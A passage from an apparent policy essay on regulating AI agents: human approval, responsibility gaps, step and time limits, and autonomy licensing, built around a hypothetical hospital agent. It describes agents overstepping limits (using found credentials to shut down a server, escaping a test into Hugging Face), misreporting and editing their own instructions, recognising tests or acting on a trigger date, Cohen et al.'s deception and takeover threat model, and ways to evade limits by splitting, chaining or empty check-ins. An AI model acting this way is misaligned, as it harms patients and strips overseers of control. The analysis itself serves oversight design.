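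This last argument is weaker for the hospital's agent, because the supplier's engineer would not have to make a better prediction than the agent. She would only have to say what the server does and whether the hospital may touch it, and she probably knows both. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-protection tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The disagreement may depend on whether the human has information that the machine lacks. An approver who sees only the agent's account of its plan has little to check it against.

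### Who takes the blame

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) opens with this case. The human in a moral crumple zone takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely needed intervention, a task people are known to do badly.

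Elish's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a clearer example. The operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and over a third of the core melted. They were trained and had the power to act, but nothing in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators lacked only one of the five requirements, knowledge, but that was enough to make most of the blame unfair.

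Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more responsibility than the officers, because they chose to use the system.

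Requiring human approval could have the same effect in the hospital, where the manager who clicked "approve" may lose her job for a decision that most people in her position would have made.

Her click could still help the patients in court. If she was careless, the hospital is vicariously liable for her mistake, so an approval requirement could restore the claim the patients lost when an agent replaced the technician. The hospital would answer that its manager did what nearly everyone does, but that is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, a US appeals court held that a whole industry's usual practice can be careless. But the patients' compensation could then depend on a finding of fault that is rather unfair to the manager.

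### Harm from acceptable steps

The officers in Detroit had one match to assess. An agent may take thousands of steps, and the harm may not be visible in any of them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of messages an hour. It declines meetings when the slot is taken or the topic seems minor, and each refusal is reasonable. After a week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, each with a plausible reason to see it, and the confidential work ends up circulating widely.

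She could have approved every one of these steps without making a mistake. Reviewing them all would have saved her little work over answering the email herself. If she had looked only at weekly totals, she would have learned of the problem after the students had missed their meetings.

The hospital's agent could do more serious harm in the same way. Suppose that on Monday it asks to stop a nightly backup that duplicates another one. On Wednesday it asks a different manager to let it move the remaining backup to cheaper storage, which will take that backup offline for a week. On Friday it asks to restart the main database to install an update. Each request makes sense alone, and the hospital can undo each step. But if the restart fails, there is no recent copy of the records. Each manager knew what she was approving and had time to think about it, but none of them approved the combination.

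Krook discusses people whom an AI agent hires online to carry out separate parts of a crime. One might deliver a package without knowing what the others are doing. Krook expects their criminal liability to depend on what they knew, since the law treats a person who unwittingly carries out someone else's crime as an innocent agent. The same reasoning should protect an approver who saw only one step.

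An approver who asks an agent for its whole plan often cannot get one, because the agent decides on later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. The agent may also produce more reasoning than anyone can read. Finally, the approver depends on the agent to describe its actions accurately, which the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did not always do.

### Better checkpoints

The most obvious improvement is to ask for approval less often. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If an approver had to consider only those, she would see about eight requests for every thousand actions, few enough to read properly. However, the estimate comes from an AI model that saw each action in isolation, so it would miss harm that builds up over several actions.

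An approver could also review the plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic, so they evidently pay more attention to plans. This doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, because people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, and Anthropic did not test them with dangerous ones. In the hospital, approving the plan would not have been enough, because the original plan was sensible and the agent discovered the supplier's server only later. Plan approval therefore works only if the agent has to ask again before doing anything the plan doesn't cover.

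Deployers can also test their approvers. Airport security staff already see fake images of weapons among the real X-rays, and Anthropic's experiment shows how to run similar tests with agents, by changing what the request says without letting the agent do anything dangerous. If an approver catches all of 20 planted requests, her employer can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than about 14% of requests like them. If she catches only three, the employer knows that her approvals provide little protection. The tests may also keep people alert, because refusing becomes a normal part of the job. They need to be realistic, or approvers will learn to recognize them rather than dangerous requests.

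Green suggests studying designs that make people form their own view before they see the machine's output. The hospital might have the manager write down what the server does before the form shows her the agent's request. If she couldn't, she would know she was the wrong person to approve it. Green would also bar government agencies from relying on human oversight until they have published evidence that it works and the public has had a chance to object. That would shift the burden of proof from the overseer to the institution that wants to use the system.

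None of this works unless approvers have time. Baum and colleagues say that an institution must treat the supervisor's time and attention as "non-negotiable", because even a well-designed system will fail if it demands too much of an unsupported person. Only the deployer can guarantee that time, since it decides how many agents to run and how many people will supervise them. The law would therefore have to place the duty on the deployer.

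If the only aim were to prevent harm, Anthropic's experiment would support using the classifier rather than any of these improvements, because it blocks a much larger share of dangerous commands than people do and doesn't get tired. But a classifier can't be held to account. When it wrongly lets an action through, no person has decided that the action was acceptable, so the question becomes who chose to rely on the classifier. A legislature concerned only with harm might therefore allow automated approval in cases where concern about the responsibility gap would lead it to require a human.

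### Arranging responsibility before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues try to answer that question without requiring a human at each step. In their proposal, the person in charge writes the agent's instructions before it starts, stating its purpose, what it may and may not do, which values matter when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must stop and ask. The research leader might write that students' requests take priority over journalists'. She would then regularly check the agent's record for patterns, such as refusing too many students, and revise the instructions.

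In return, she accepts what the authors call strict moral answerability. If the agent causes a kind of harm that her role required her to guard against, she must explain and justify how she set the agent up, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the particular accident. The authors argue this is fair because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that kind of harm. She deserves blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. If the agent ignored good instructions because of a defect in the system, the provider must answer too, and each answers in full rather than for a share.

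This seems a better account of responsibility for agents than one based on individual approvals. The research leader could hardly know about each email, but she could decide in advance that students matter. The account also identifies the right time to judge whether someone was careful. In the hospital, that was when the group gave its agent broad access and two weeks to use it.

The paper's account doesn't close every responsibility gap. It distinguishes answerability from blame, so the culpability gap remains where everyone was careful, and it leaves open who should pay compensation. It covers only a single person supervising one or more agents. The paper says the account needs further work where the person in charge is really an institution or where several people share the oversight, and both are true of a hospital group. The paper also acknowledges that written instructions and scheduled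 inspections can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does.

Their view does support one temporary restriction. They think people should postpone using agents in high-risk work until developers can build agents that follow such instructions and keep records a supervisor can read.

### When the approver is responsible

The rule drafted for the hospital penalizes a deployer whose agent acts without approval, but an approval that took 1.2 seconds would satisfy it. Four more clauses would fix this.

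6. The deployer must give approvers the training they need, and no more requests than they have time to check.
7. Nobody may penalize an approver for refusing a request or asking for more information.
8. The deployer must regularly test approvers with planted requests and keep the results.
9. An approval given in breach of clauses 6 to 8 does not count, and the deployer is liable as if nobody had approved the action.

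Suppose the agent sends the supplier's engineer a request to shut the server down, with a note that it has no information about who relies on the server. She gets only two or three such requests a month and knows that this server sends test results to the wards. If she approves the request because she is in a hurry to leave, she is to blame for what happens to the patients, and they can reasonably make a claim against her employer as well. In this case, requiring approval makes someone responsible, whereas no one would have been if the agent had acted alone.

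Suppose the request goes to the hospital's IT manager instead. It is her sixtieth that day, it describes the server as an unexplained monthly cost, and her director has complained about delays. She can tell the patients what she saw on her screen, but it would be unfair to blame her for the shutdown. The director and the people who designed the process had more control over the outcome than she did, and clause 9 would make the hospital liable.

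In a third, harder case, the engineer reads the request carefully, but the agent has named the wrong server, and nothing she could reasonably have checked would have revealed the mistake. She approves, and patients are harmed. She met all the requirements except knowledge, which she lacked through no fault of her own. If the developer and the hospital were careful too, nobody is to blame, just as in the original story. Human authorization can make this outcome rarer, but it can't rule it out while approvers rely on agents for information about what they are approving.

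## Can the law define and ban long, self-directed operation?

Approving actions one at a time does little to prevent harm that builds up over many acceptable steps, like the two backup changes and the restart that could have made the hospital lose its records. A ban on long-horizon operation would address this harm more directly by making the agent stop regularly for a human check. Several writers have proposed similar bans, but they disagree about what the law should measure.

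### Bans on building certain agents

The most drastic proposal comes from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They would forbid developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. They worry mainly about a system that plans over long periods far more effectively than people do. If a company trains such a system to maximize a reward that people can withhold, a plan that deceives those people or takes control away from them may earn more reward than one that leaves them in charge.

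Cohen and colleagues would ban building these systems because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers may have to give a system a chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, even though they were far from the systems Cohen and colleagues describe.

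The hospital's agent would probably fall outside this ban, because shutting down a server doesn't take superhuman planning.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They consider how handing over more control to agents affects each of 14 values, from accuracy to sustainability. Some of the effects are mixed, since a more autonomous agent can also be more helpful, but they conclude that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer agents over which people keep some control.

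Their definition has little to do with how long an agent runs. An agent that writes and runs an unforeseen script in ten seconds might be fully autonomous, while one that uses a fixed set of tools for a month is not. The definition is also hard to apply in advance. OpenAI meant its agents to write code inside a closed test, so the agents would have seemed to be within their constraints until they found a way out of the test.

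In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) object instead to AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. That objection wouldn't cover the hospital's agent either, because it was still trying to cut IT costs when it did the damage.

### Osogami's limit on consecutive actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) comes closest to proposing a ban on long operation, with a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. Designers can exclude obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from what an agent can do. The remaining actions, such as searching the web or writing a document, are harmless one at a time, and a few together are not much riskier. But nobody can be sure that a machine-optimized sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe. Osogami prefers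 counting actions to watching for dangerous situations because nobody can list every situation that might lead to a catastrophe.

In its simplest form, the rule allows an agent to take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Osogami supports this with a mathematical argument. Give every sequence a danger score, and call it acceptable if the score is 0 or less. Assume that adding one action raises the score by at most 1. If every sequence of T − 1 actions scores −1 or less, every sequence of T actions scores at most

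−1 + 1 = 0,

and is therefore acceptable.

Suppose a regulator has good evidence that all runs of up to 999 actions score −1 or less. It can allow 1,000 actions. It can't yet allow 1,001, because it knows only that runs of 1,000 score at most 0, which leaves no margin for another action. It first has to observe runs of 1,000 and find evidence that they also score −1 or less. Each further increase needs new evidence in this way, whereas in a mathematical induction a single proof covers every later number. Without that evidence, the argument would resemble the paradox of the heap, in which one more grain of sand never makes a heap, so no amount of sand is ever a heap.

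If each review took a week, collecting the evidence to raise the limit from 1,000 actions to 10,000, one action at a time, would take 9,000 weeks, or about 173 years. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but perhaps not by that much. A regulator that doubled the limit at each review would pass 10,000 after four reviews, but a run of 2,000 actions is much less like a run of 1,000 than a run of 1,001 is.

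One way the reasoning can fail is if a single action raises the danger by far more than the assumed amount. Restarting the hospital's database would have been routine a week earlier, but it is dangerous when one backup is stopped and the other is offline. Osogami assumes that no single action is catastrophic when taken from a safe state, and acknowledges that this is false for some sets of actions. The proposed solution is to remove the dangerous actions. But an agent with a command line has, in effect, one action, "run this command", which covers everything from listing files to erasing them.

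Osogami says that an agent is "not yet fit for deployment" if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. That condition might exclude most general-purpose agents, even those that run only briefly, so it could restrict autonomy more than the limit on how long an agent may run.

The evidence about shorter runs may also be misleading. An agent that chooses among ten actions can produce 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 actions, so testers can see only a sample. A more capable model will choose different sequences, so last year's clean record may be a poor guide to this year's agent. Osogami also warns that an agent might recognize a test, or behave harmlessly until a particular date. Even if an agent doesn't behave differently in tests, thousands of runs without a disaster can't rule out a rare one, just as drug trials can miss rare side effects. Such evidence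 isn't reassuring when the possible disaster is human extinction.

Finally, human approval resets the count but doesn't undo what the agent has done. The argument holds only if each run leaves the world in a safe state. A hundred runs of 1,000 actions are no safer than one run of 100,000 if nobody examines the accumulated changes between runs.

Osogami suggests enforcing the limit by having developers or deployers submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and evidence that shorter runs are safe. The agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. A counter the agent can't access would be better, since the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own operating instructions.

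### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would limit a property of the model itself. They break agency into three traits:

- preference rigidity, which is keeping the same preferences from task to task;
- independent operation, which is carrying on without asking for help;
- goal persistence, which is trying other approaches when one fails.

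Boddy and Joseph propose measuring these traits with linear probes. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a linear probe is a simple formula that uses those numbers to estimate how strongly a trait is present. Earlier researchers used probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on multi-step tasks and give each trait a "slider" from −1 to 1. While the agent works, software would adjust the model's internal numbers until the probe's reading matched the slider.

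Regulators could then set stricter limits for sensitive uses and a hard ceiling above which nobody could develop or deploy an agent. Boddy and Joseph compare the ceiling to emission standards and limits on nuclear material.

They haven't yet built the sliders, and they say the approach needs empirical validation. The comparison with emission standards also suggests a problem, because Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during the tests. A developer might similarly produce a good reading without changing much about what the agent does. In the hospital, a limit on goal persistence might have made no difference, because the credentials worked at the first attempt. A limit on independent operation might have helped if it had made the agent ask whose server it had found.

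### Danger or missing responsibility

All of these proposals are responses to danger. Cohen and colleagues, Osogami, and Boddy and Joseph are mainly concerned with catastrophes, including human extinction. Adewumi and colleagues also put existential threat first, followed by the risk that AI systems will have the wrong values. Mitchell and colleagues argue from a wider range of risks to people, and mention accountability only briefly, when they discuss weapons. Boddy and Joseph say that testing would provide accountability for failures and that insurance would compensate victims, but they don't justify the hard ceiling on those grounds. If a rich developer accepted full responsibility for a superhuman planning agent, these writers would have little reason to withdraw their objections.

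One possible argument for regular checks is based on responsibility. A manager who starts an agent is responsible for what she could foresee at the time. As the agent finds new information and acts on it, her original decision explains less and less of what it does. A regular check would give someone an up-to-date understanding of the work and a fair chance to stop it.

But this argument supports limiting an agent's unexpected actions more than limiting how long it runs. The hospital's manager lost track of the agent when it found the credentials, which could have happened in the first hour. If an agent does exactly what she expected for a month, she is still as responsible for it at the end of the month as she was at the start.

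### What a prohibition has to make clear

Critics say autonomy is too vague to regulate because it is a matter of degree. Nothing obvious happens at the 500th step or the 24th hour that would justify setting a legal limit there.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that a criminal law violates the constitutional right to due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". A law must give fair notice of what it forbids and enough guidance to prevent officials from enforcing it arbitrarily. Courts are more tolerant of business regulations with civil penalties, partly because companies can take advice before they act. The European Court of Human Rights requires that people be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what the law forbids, but it doesn't demand absolute certainty.

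A crime of deploying an "excessively autonomous" agent would probably fail the American test. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" might fail too, unless the statute specified which constraints count. A civil rule barring agents from running for more than 24 hours without a human check would almost certainly pass.

Montana's speed limits show the difference between a vague standard and a numerical limit. In the 1990s, the state's daytime rule for cars on open highways required only a "reasonable and proper" speed. A driver ticketed for doing 85 miles an hour challenged the rule, and the state's supreme court struck it down as too vague in *State v. Stanko* (1998). The legislature introduced numerical limits the next year. A numerical limit is better than making drivers guess what is legal, even if 75 miles an hour isn't an exact boundary between safe and dangerous driving.

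So a legislature can write a ban precise enough for courts to apply, but finding a numerical threshold that separates dangerous agents from harmless ones is harder.

### Four yardsticks

Suppose the hospital's agent finds the credentials on the ninth day, after 2,900 steps, and shuts down the server 20 steps and ten minutes later. Now suppose an archive has an agent turn 600,000 scanned catalogue cards into a database. The agent works on a copy, with no internet connection. It reads one card and writes one entry every second for a week, for a total of 1.2 million steps.

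The table applies four possible limits to both jobs. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Limit | Hospital's agent | Catalogue job |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps without approval | Stops five times before it finds the credentials | Stops about every four minutes, or 2,400 times |
| 24 hours without approval | Stops eight times before it finds the credentials | Stops six times |
| A task of 40 human hours | Forbidden if a contractor would need more than a week | Either 10,000 hours or one minute, depending on how one counts |
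| Five permissions | Forbidden, because it needs access to dozens of systems | Allowed, because it needs only two |

The limit on steps burdens the harmless job far more than the harmful one. It would also probably fail to prevent the shutdown. At each of the five stops, the manager would see closed accounts and tidy storage and tell the agent to continue. A check would help only if it fell in the 20 steps between the agent finding the credentials and shutting down the server. The chance of that is 4% with a check every 500 steps, and about 0.7% with a daily check and a ten-minute window.

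Elapsed time is easier to measure than steps because an hour has a fixed definition. But a time limit restricts slow agents more than fast ones. If a deployer doubled its agent's speed, the agent could do twice as much unchecked work within the same limit.

Measuring tasks in human hours would correct for an agent's speed, and the evaluation organisation METR already uses this measure to assess how difficult a task is for an AI agent. However, somebody has to estimate how long a person would take. If clerks need a minute for each card, the catalogue represents 10,000 hours of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* would instead count it as a one-minute task, because it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This seems right as a measure of difficulty, but a legislature might reasonably care about the total amount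 of unsupervised work.

The estimates are also rough. METR mostly uses the times of skilled contractors who are new to the project, and someone familiar with it could be much faster. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change METR's results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 40-hour limit into anything from about 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Human hours are therefore an uneven measure of an agent's abilities and an even worse measure of danger, since a person can shut down a server in seconds.

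Counting permissions separates the two jobs best, but a count is crude because one administrator account may give access to every system in the hospital, while ten permissions to read public files are harmless. The agent also used credentials that nobody had given it, which a count made at the start would have missed. A list of the systems an agent may enter, as in the hospital rule drafted earlier, serves the same purpose better than a count.

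### Splitting, chaining and empty check-ins

A deployer could avoid these limits in several ways. It could split the hospital's two-week job into fourteen one-day jobs, with the agent leaving notes each evening for the next morning. Each job would meet the 24-hour limit and probably the 40-hour one. The deployer could also avoid the limit on permissions by dividing the work among ten agents with five permissions each.

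Chaining agents has a similar effect. After 499 steps, one agent can start another and pass on a summary, and the count begins again. An agent can also put 10,000 commands into a single script and run it as one step. Osogami would let developers propose their own definition of a step, subject to a regulator's review, and would count only actions that affect the outside world. That seems sensible, but developers would have a reason to define steps broadly, since fewer would then count toward the limit.

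The easiest way to evade a limit on steps or running time is an empty check-in. Someone clicks "continue" every 500 steps without reading anything, or a second program does the clicking. Each click resets both the step count and the clock. It doesn't affect a limit on human hours or permissions, unless the law lets an approval extend those too.

Osogami partly addresses chaining by counting the actions of all the cooperating agents together. A central program can keep the total if it directs the agents, but otherwise they would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The Hugging Face incident came close to this, because hundreds of agents shared discoveries on a message board that OpenAI had not meant them to have. A limit on each agent would have missed most of what they did together.

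American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. A limit on agents could likewise treat several runs as one if they serve the same goal or pass work to one another. Courts would sometimes have to decide what counts as the same goal. That would bring back a little of the vagueness, but mainly for deployers that have arranged their work to stay just below the limit.

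### Speed limits and compute thresholds

Defenders of a cap reply that the law routinely relies on rough proxies, such as speed limits. The EU's AI Act uses one too when it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Speed is a good proxy for risk because the energy of a crash increases with the square of the speed. The number of steps an agent takes is a weaker proxy. Osogami acknowledges that it doesn't measure risk directly, and argues only that longer sequences of steps allow more outcomes, including more dangerous ones.

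Rules on lorry drivers' hours may be a better comparison. In the EU, drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel, and a device in the cab records their driving. The rule works because tiredness builds up with time and rest reduces it. An agent doesn't get tired, but unreviewed changes build up while it works, and a check reduces that backlog only if somebody reads the changes.

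Compute thresholds show how a proxy can go out of date. Osogami thinks training compute predicted the abilities of older language models fairly well because they had similar designs. It predicts much less for agents that gain abilities by reasoning at length while they work. Critics also call the thresholds arbitrary. But a developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold can still sell it and only takes on extra duties, such as providing technical documentation. A ban does much more damage when the proxy is wrong. A rough number is therefore easier to defend as a trigger for closer review than as a prohibition, as the catalogue job shows.

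### How long agents work unattended

METR's best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

These horizons have grown quickly. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May, METR warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*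 (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours would exceed 400 hours within a year. A limit set in human hours could go from affecting only the most capable agents to affecting ordinary ones before a legislature had time to amend it.

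The gains are smaller where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The laboratories' own figures for everyday work are much lower too. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with an estimate based on METR's trend. The trend suggests that agents can complete 26.7-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which implies task lengths of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and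 9 minutes for Google. Naam thinks the benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. The difference is probably partly because benchmark tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while real work often isn't.

None of these numbers measures how long agents run without a check. Anthropic's study of Claude Code comes closer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while a typical turn lasted less than a minute. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the longest turns are probably longer now. The study also doesn't cover companies that run agents around the clock.

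A 24-hour limit would therefore forbid very little of what people do with coding assistants. It would mainly affect overnight and multi-day jobs like the hospital's and the archive's. A limit on tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours would affect the most capable models on the longest tasks they can complete. A ban on agents that write and run their own code could forbid Claude Code and its competitors today, if courts read "beyond predefined constraints" broadly.

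The ban Cohen and colleagues propose probably wouldn't cover today's public models, since METR's results on judgment suggest they don't yet plan far better than people over long periods. Nobody can say what Boddy and Joseph's limit would forbid until someone builds the tool for measuring it and chooses a threshold.

### A limit on unreviewed changes

If the reason for a limit is that unexamined changes build up, the law could limit those changes directly. Two more clauses would add such a limit to the hospital's rule.

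10. An agent that can change anything outside an isolated workspace must stop at least once every 24 hours. It may not continue until a named person has reviewed everything it has changed since the task began.
11. Agents that pursue the same goal, or continue one another's work, count as one agent.

The protections for approvers in clauses 6 to 9, including enough time and regular tests, would also apply to these reviewers, so a quick click would not count as a review.

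The archive's agent could run all week because it works on a copy. This exemption depends on the agent staying isolated. Isolation failed at OpenAI, so the archive would also have to monitor the agent's connections. At the hospital, the daily review would probably come too late to prevent the shutdown, so clause 1 would still have to stop the agent at the login.

The daily review would help most with the backups. On Wednesday evening, one person would see that the agent had taken one backup offline that day after stopping the other on Monday. She could object before Friday's restart, although no single request had looked dangerous. If the agent made 5,000 changes a day, she couldn't read them all, and the hospital would have to slow it down, give it a smaller job or hire more reviewers.

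## Could AI agents be licensed by level of autonomy?

A 24-hour limit would apply equally to the hospital's agent and the archive's unless the law exempted one. A licensing system could set a different limit for each. A regulator, or a body it appointed, would examine an agent and decide how much it may do on its own in a particular setting. Running the agent with more autonomy than its license allowed would be illegal.

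### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without involving a user. Each of its five levels gives the user a different role. The last column of the table applies the levels to the hospital's agent.

| Level | User's role | Control the user must have | The hospital's agent at this level |
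|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and starts or approves every action | Suggests accounts to close when the manager asks |
| L2 | Collaborator | Can take over at any time and see all progress | Shares out the list of accounts with the manager |
| L3 | Consultant | Can give detailed feedback | Does most of the work but asks what matters to the hospital |
| L4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and can set conditions for asking | Works alone until it is stuck or needs approval |
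| L5 | Observer | Has an emergency off switch | Works alone for two weeks while the manager can only read its log or stop it |

An L3 agent asks for the user's views, while an L4 agent makes its own choice and asks the user to approve or reject it. At L3, the agent might have asked what the supplier's server was for, whereas at L4 it might have asked only whether it could shut the server down.

It might not even have asked that. An L4 agent asks for a password when it needs one, but the hospital's agent had already found one, so it had no need to ask. Feng and colleagues recognize that an agent may not reliably know which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

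An agent can have a high level of autonomy without being dangerous. Feng and colleagues describe one that runs unsupervised in the background but can use only a calculator. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment. Such an environment would suit the archive's catalogue job.

Their definition of a user includes other AI agents, so an L4 agent could get all its approvals from another agent, with no person involved. The definition may be useful for describing software, but a law meant to keep someone responsible would have to require a human user.

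### Getting and losing a certificate

Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party could issue "autonomy certificates". Each certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent wants an L4 certificate for work on hospitals' own IT systems. The developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent will behave at L4 and no higher. Part of the case might be that the agent always asks before using credentials nobody gave it.

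The certifier then runs its own private tests. It might build a mock hospital network, leave a supplier's password in a configuration file and see what the agent does. If the agent asks for permission in all 200 trials, the certifier can be 95% confident that the agent would fail to ask in fewer than about 1.5% of similar situations. If the agent logs in without asking in any trial, the developer has to change the agent or the autonomy case and apply again.

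Feng and colleagues also propose a general way to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches the required score, it is L5. If not, a tester becomes more involved in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

How much help an agent needs seems to be the wrong measure for a licence. A regulator needs to know how often the agent will ask for help, which may have little to do with how much it needs. An incompetent agent that never asks would do badly alone and might therefore be given a low autonomy level, even though it especially needs supervision.

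A certificate lapses if the agent or its environment changes. For example, if the developer adds a tool that can edit databases, the developer has to apply again. The certifier could review a minor update more quickly, though. A licensing law would also need a way to withdraw a certificate after an accident, which the proposal doesn't cover.

In the hospital case, the agent left its certified environment when it logged in to the supplier's server, so the login alone would have been a breach. A certificate can't block a login by itself, but Feng and colleagues would store it with the agent's other data, where outside developers and agents could read it. The supplier could set its server to refuse any agent without a certificate for that server, though this would work only if the server could detect that an agent was logging in.

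Feng and colleagues mainly want certificates to inform developers and auditors. They would become a cap on autonomy only if the law required them.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent's autonomy from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full). It also rates the agent's effect on its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can handle. A licence based on autonomy alone would treat AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to a computer, because both score A.3. But AlphaGo scores only E.1 for its effect on its surroundings, because it can change nothing outside the game, while Claude scores E.3.

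In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework from ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. That rating determines the highest level of autonomy they may allow it, from A1 to A5. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, where a person starts every task, the system has to be redesigned.

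One of the company's systems finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out what caused them and runs jobs to fill them. It could do this unsupervised (C4), but a person has to approve consequential actions (A3) because a faulty repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but the company only lets it give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a bad equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

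Zheng and colleagues tie this framework to responsibility by saying that an agent's autonomy should not exceed the "level of accountability the human organization is prepared to accept". The rule is sensible for a company that risks its own data. But if patients or customers are at risk, the company may be prepared to accept too much risk, so a regulator would have to set the limit.

The three scales can classify the same agent differently. Suppose the hospital reintroduces its agent under the rule drafted earlier, so that it does routine work alone but asks a named person before any consequential action.

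| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | The person only gives approvals |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | The agent relies on a person for critical decisions |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | The agent needs approval for anything it can't easily reverse |

A law that required a licence above level 3 would cover this agent on the first scale but not on the other two. The lower levels don't match either. An agent at L2 on the first scale carries out its own share of the work, while one at A2 on ExxonMobil's scale may only give advice. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that researchers don't agree on what counts as an agent. A statute could avoid most of this confusion by stating what an agent may do at each level, just as a ban on long operation would have to define a step.

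### The licence for self-driving cars

Many of these scales borrow from one for cars. SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers, defines six levels:

- Level 0: a person does all the driving.
- Level 1: one automated system helps the driver.
- Level 2: several automated functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over.
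- Level 4: the car drives itself in certain conditions and needs no driver to intervene.
- Level 5: the car drives itself in all conditions.

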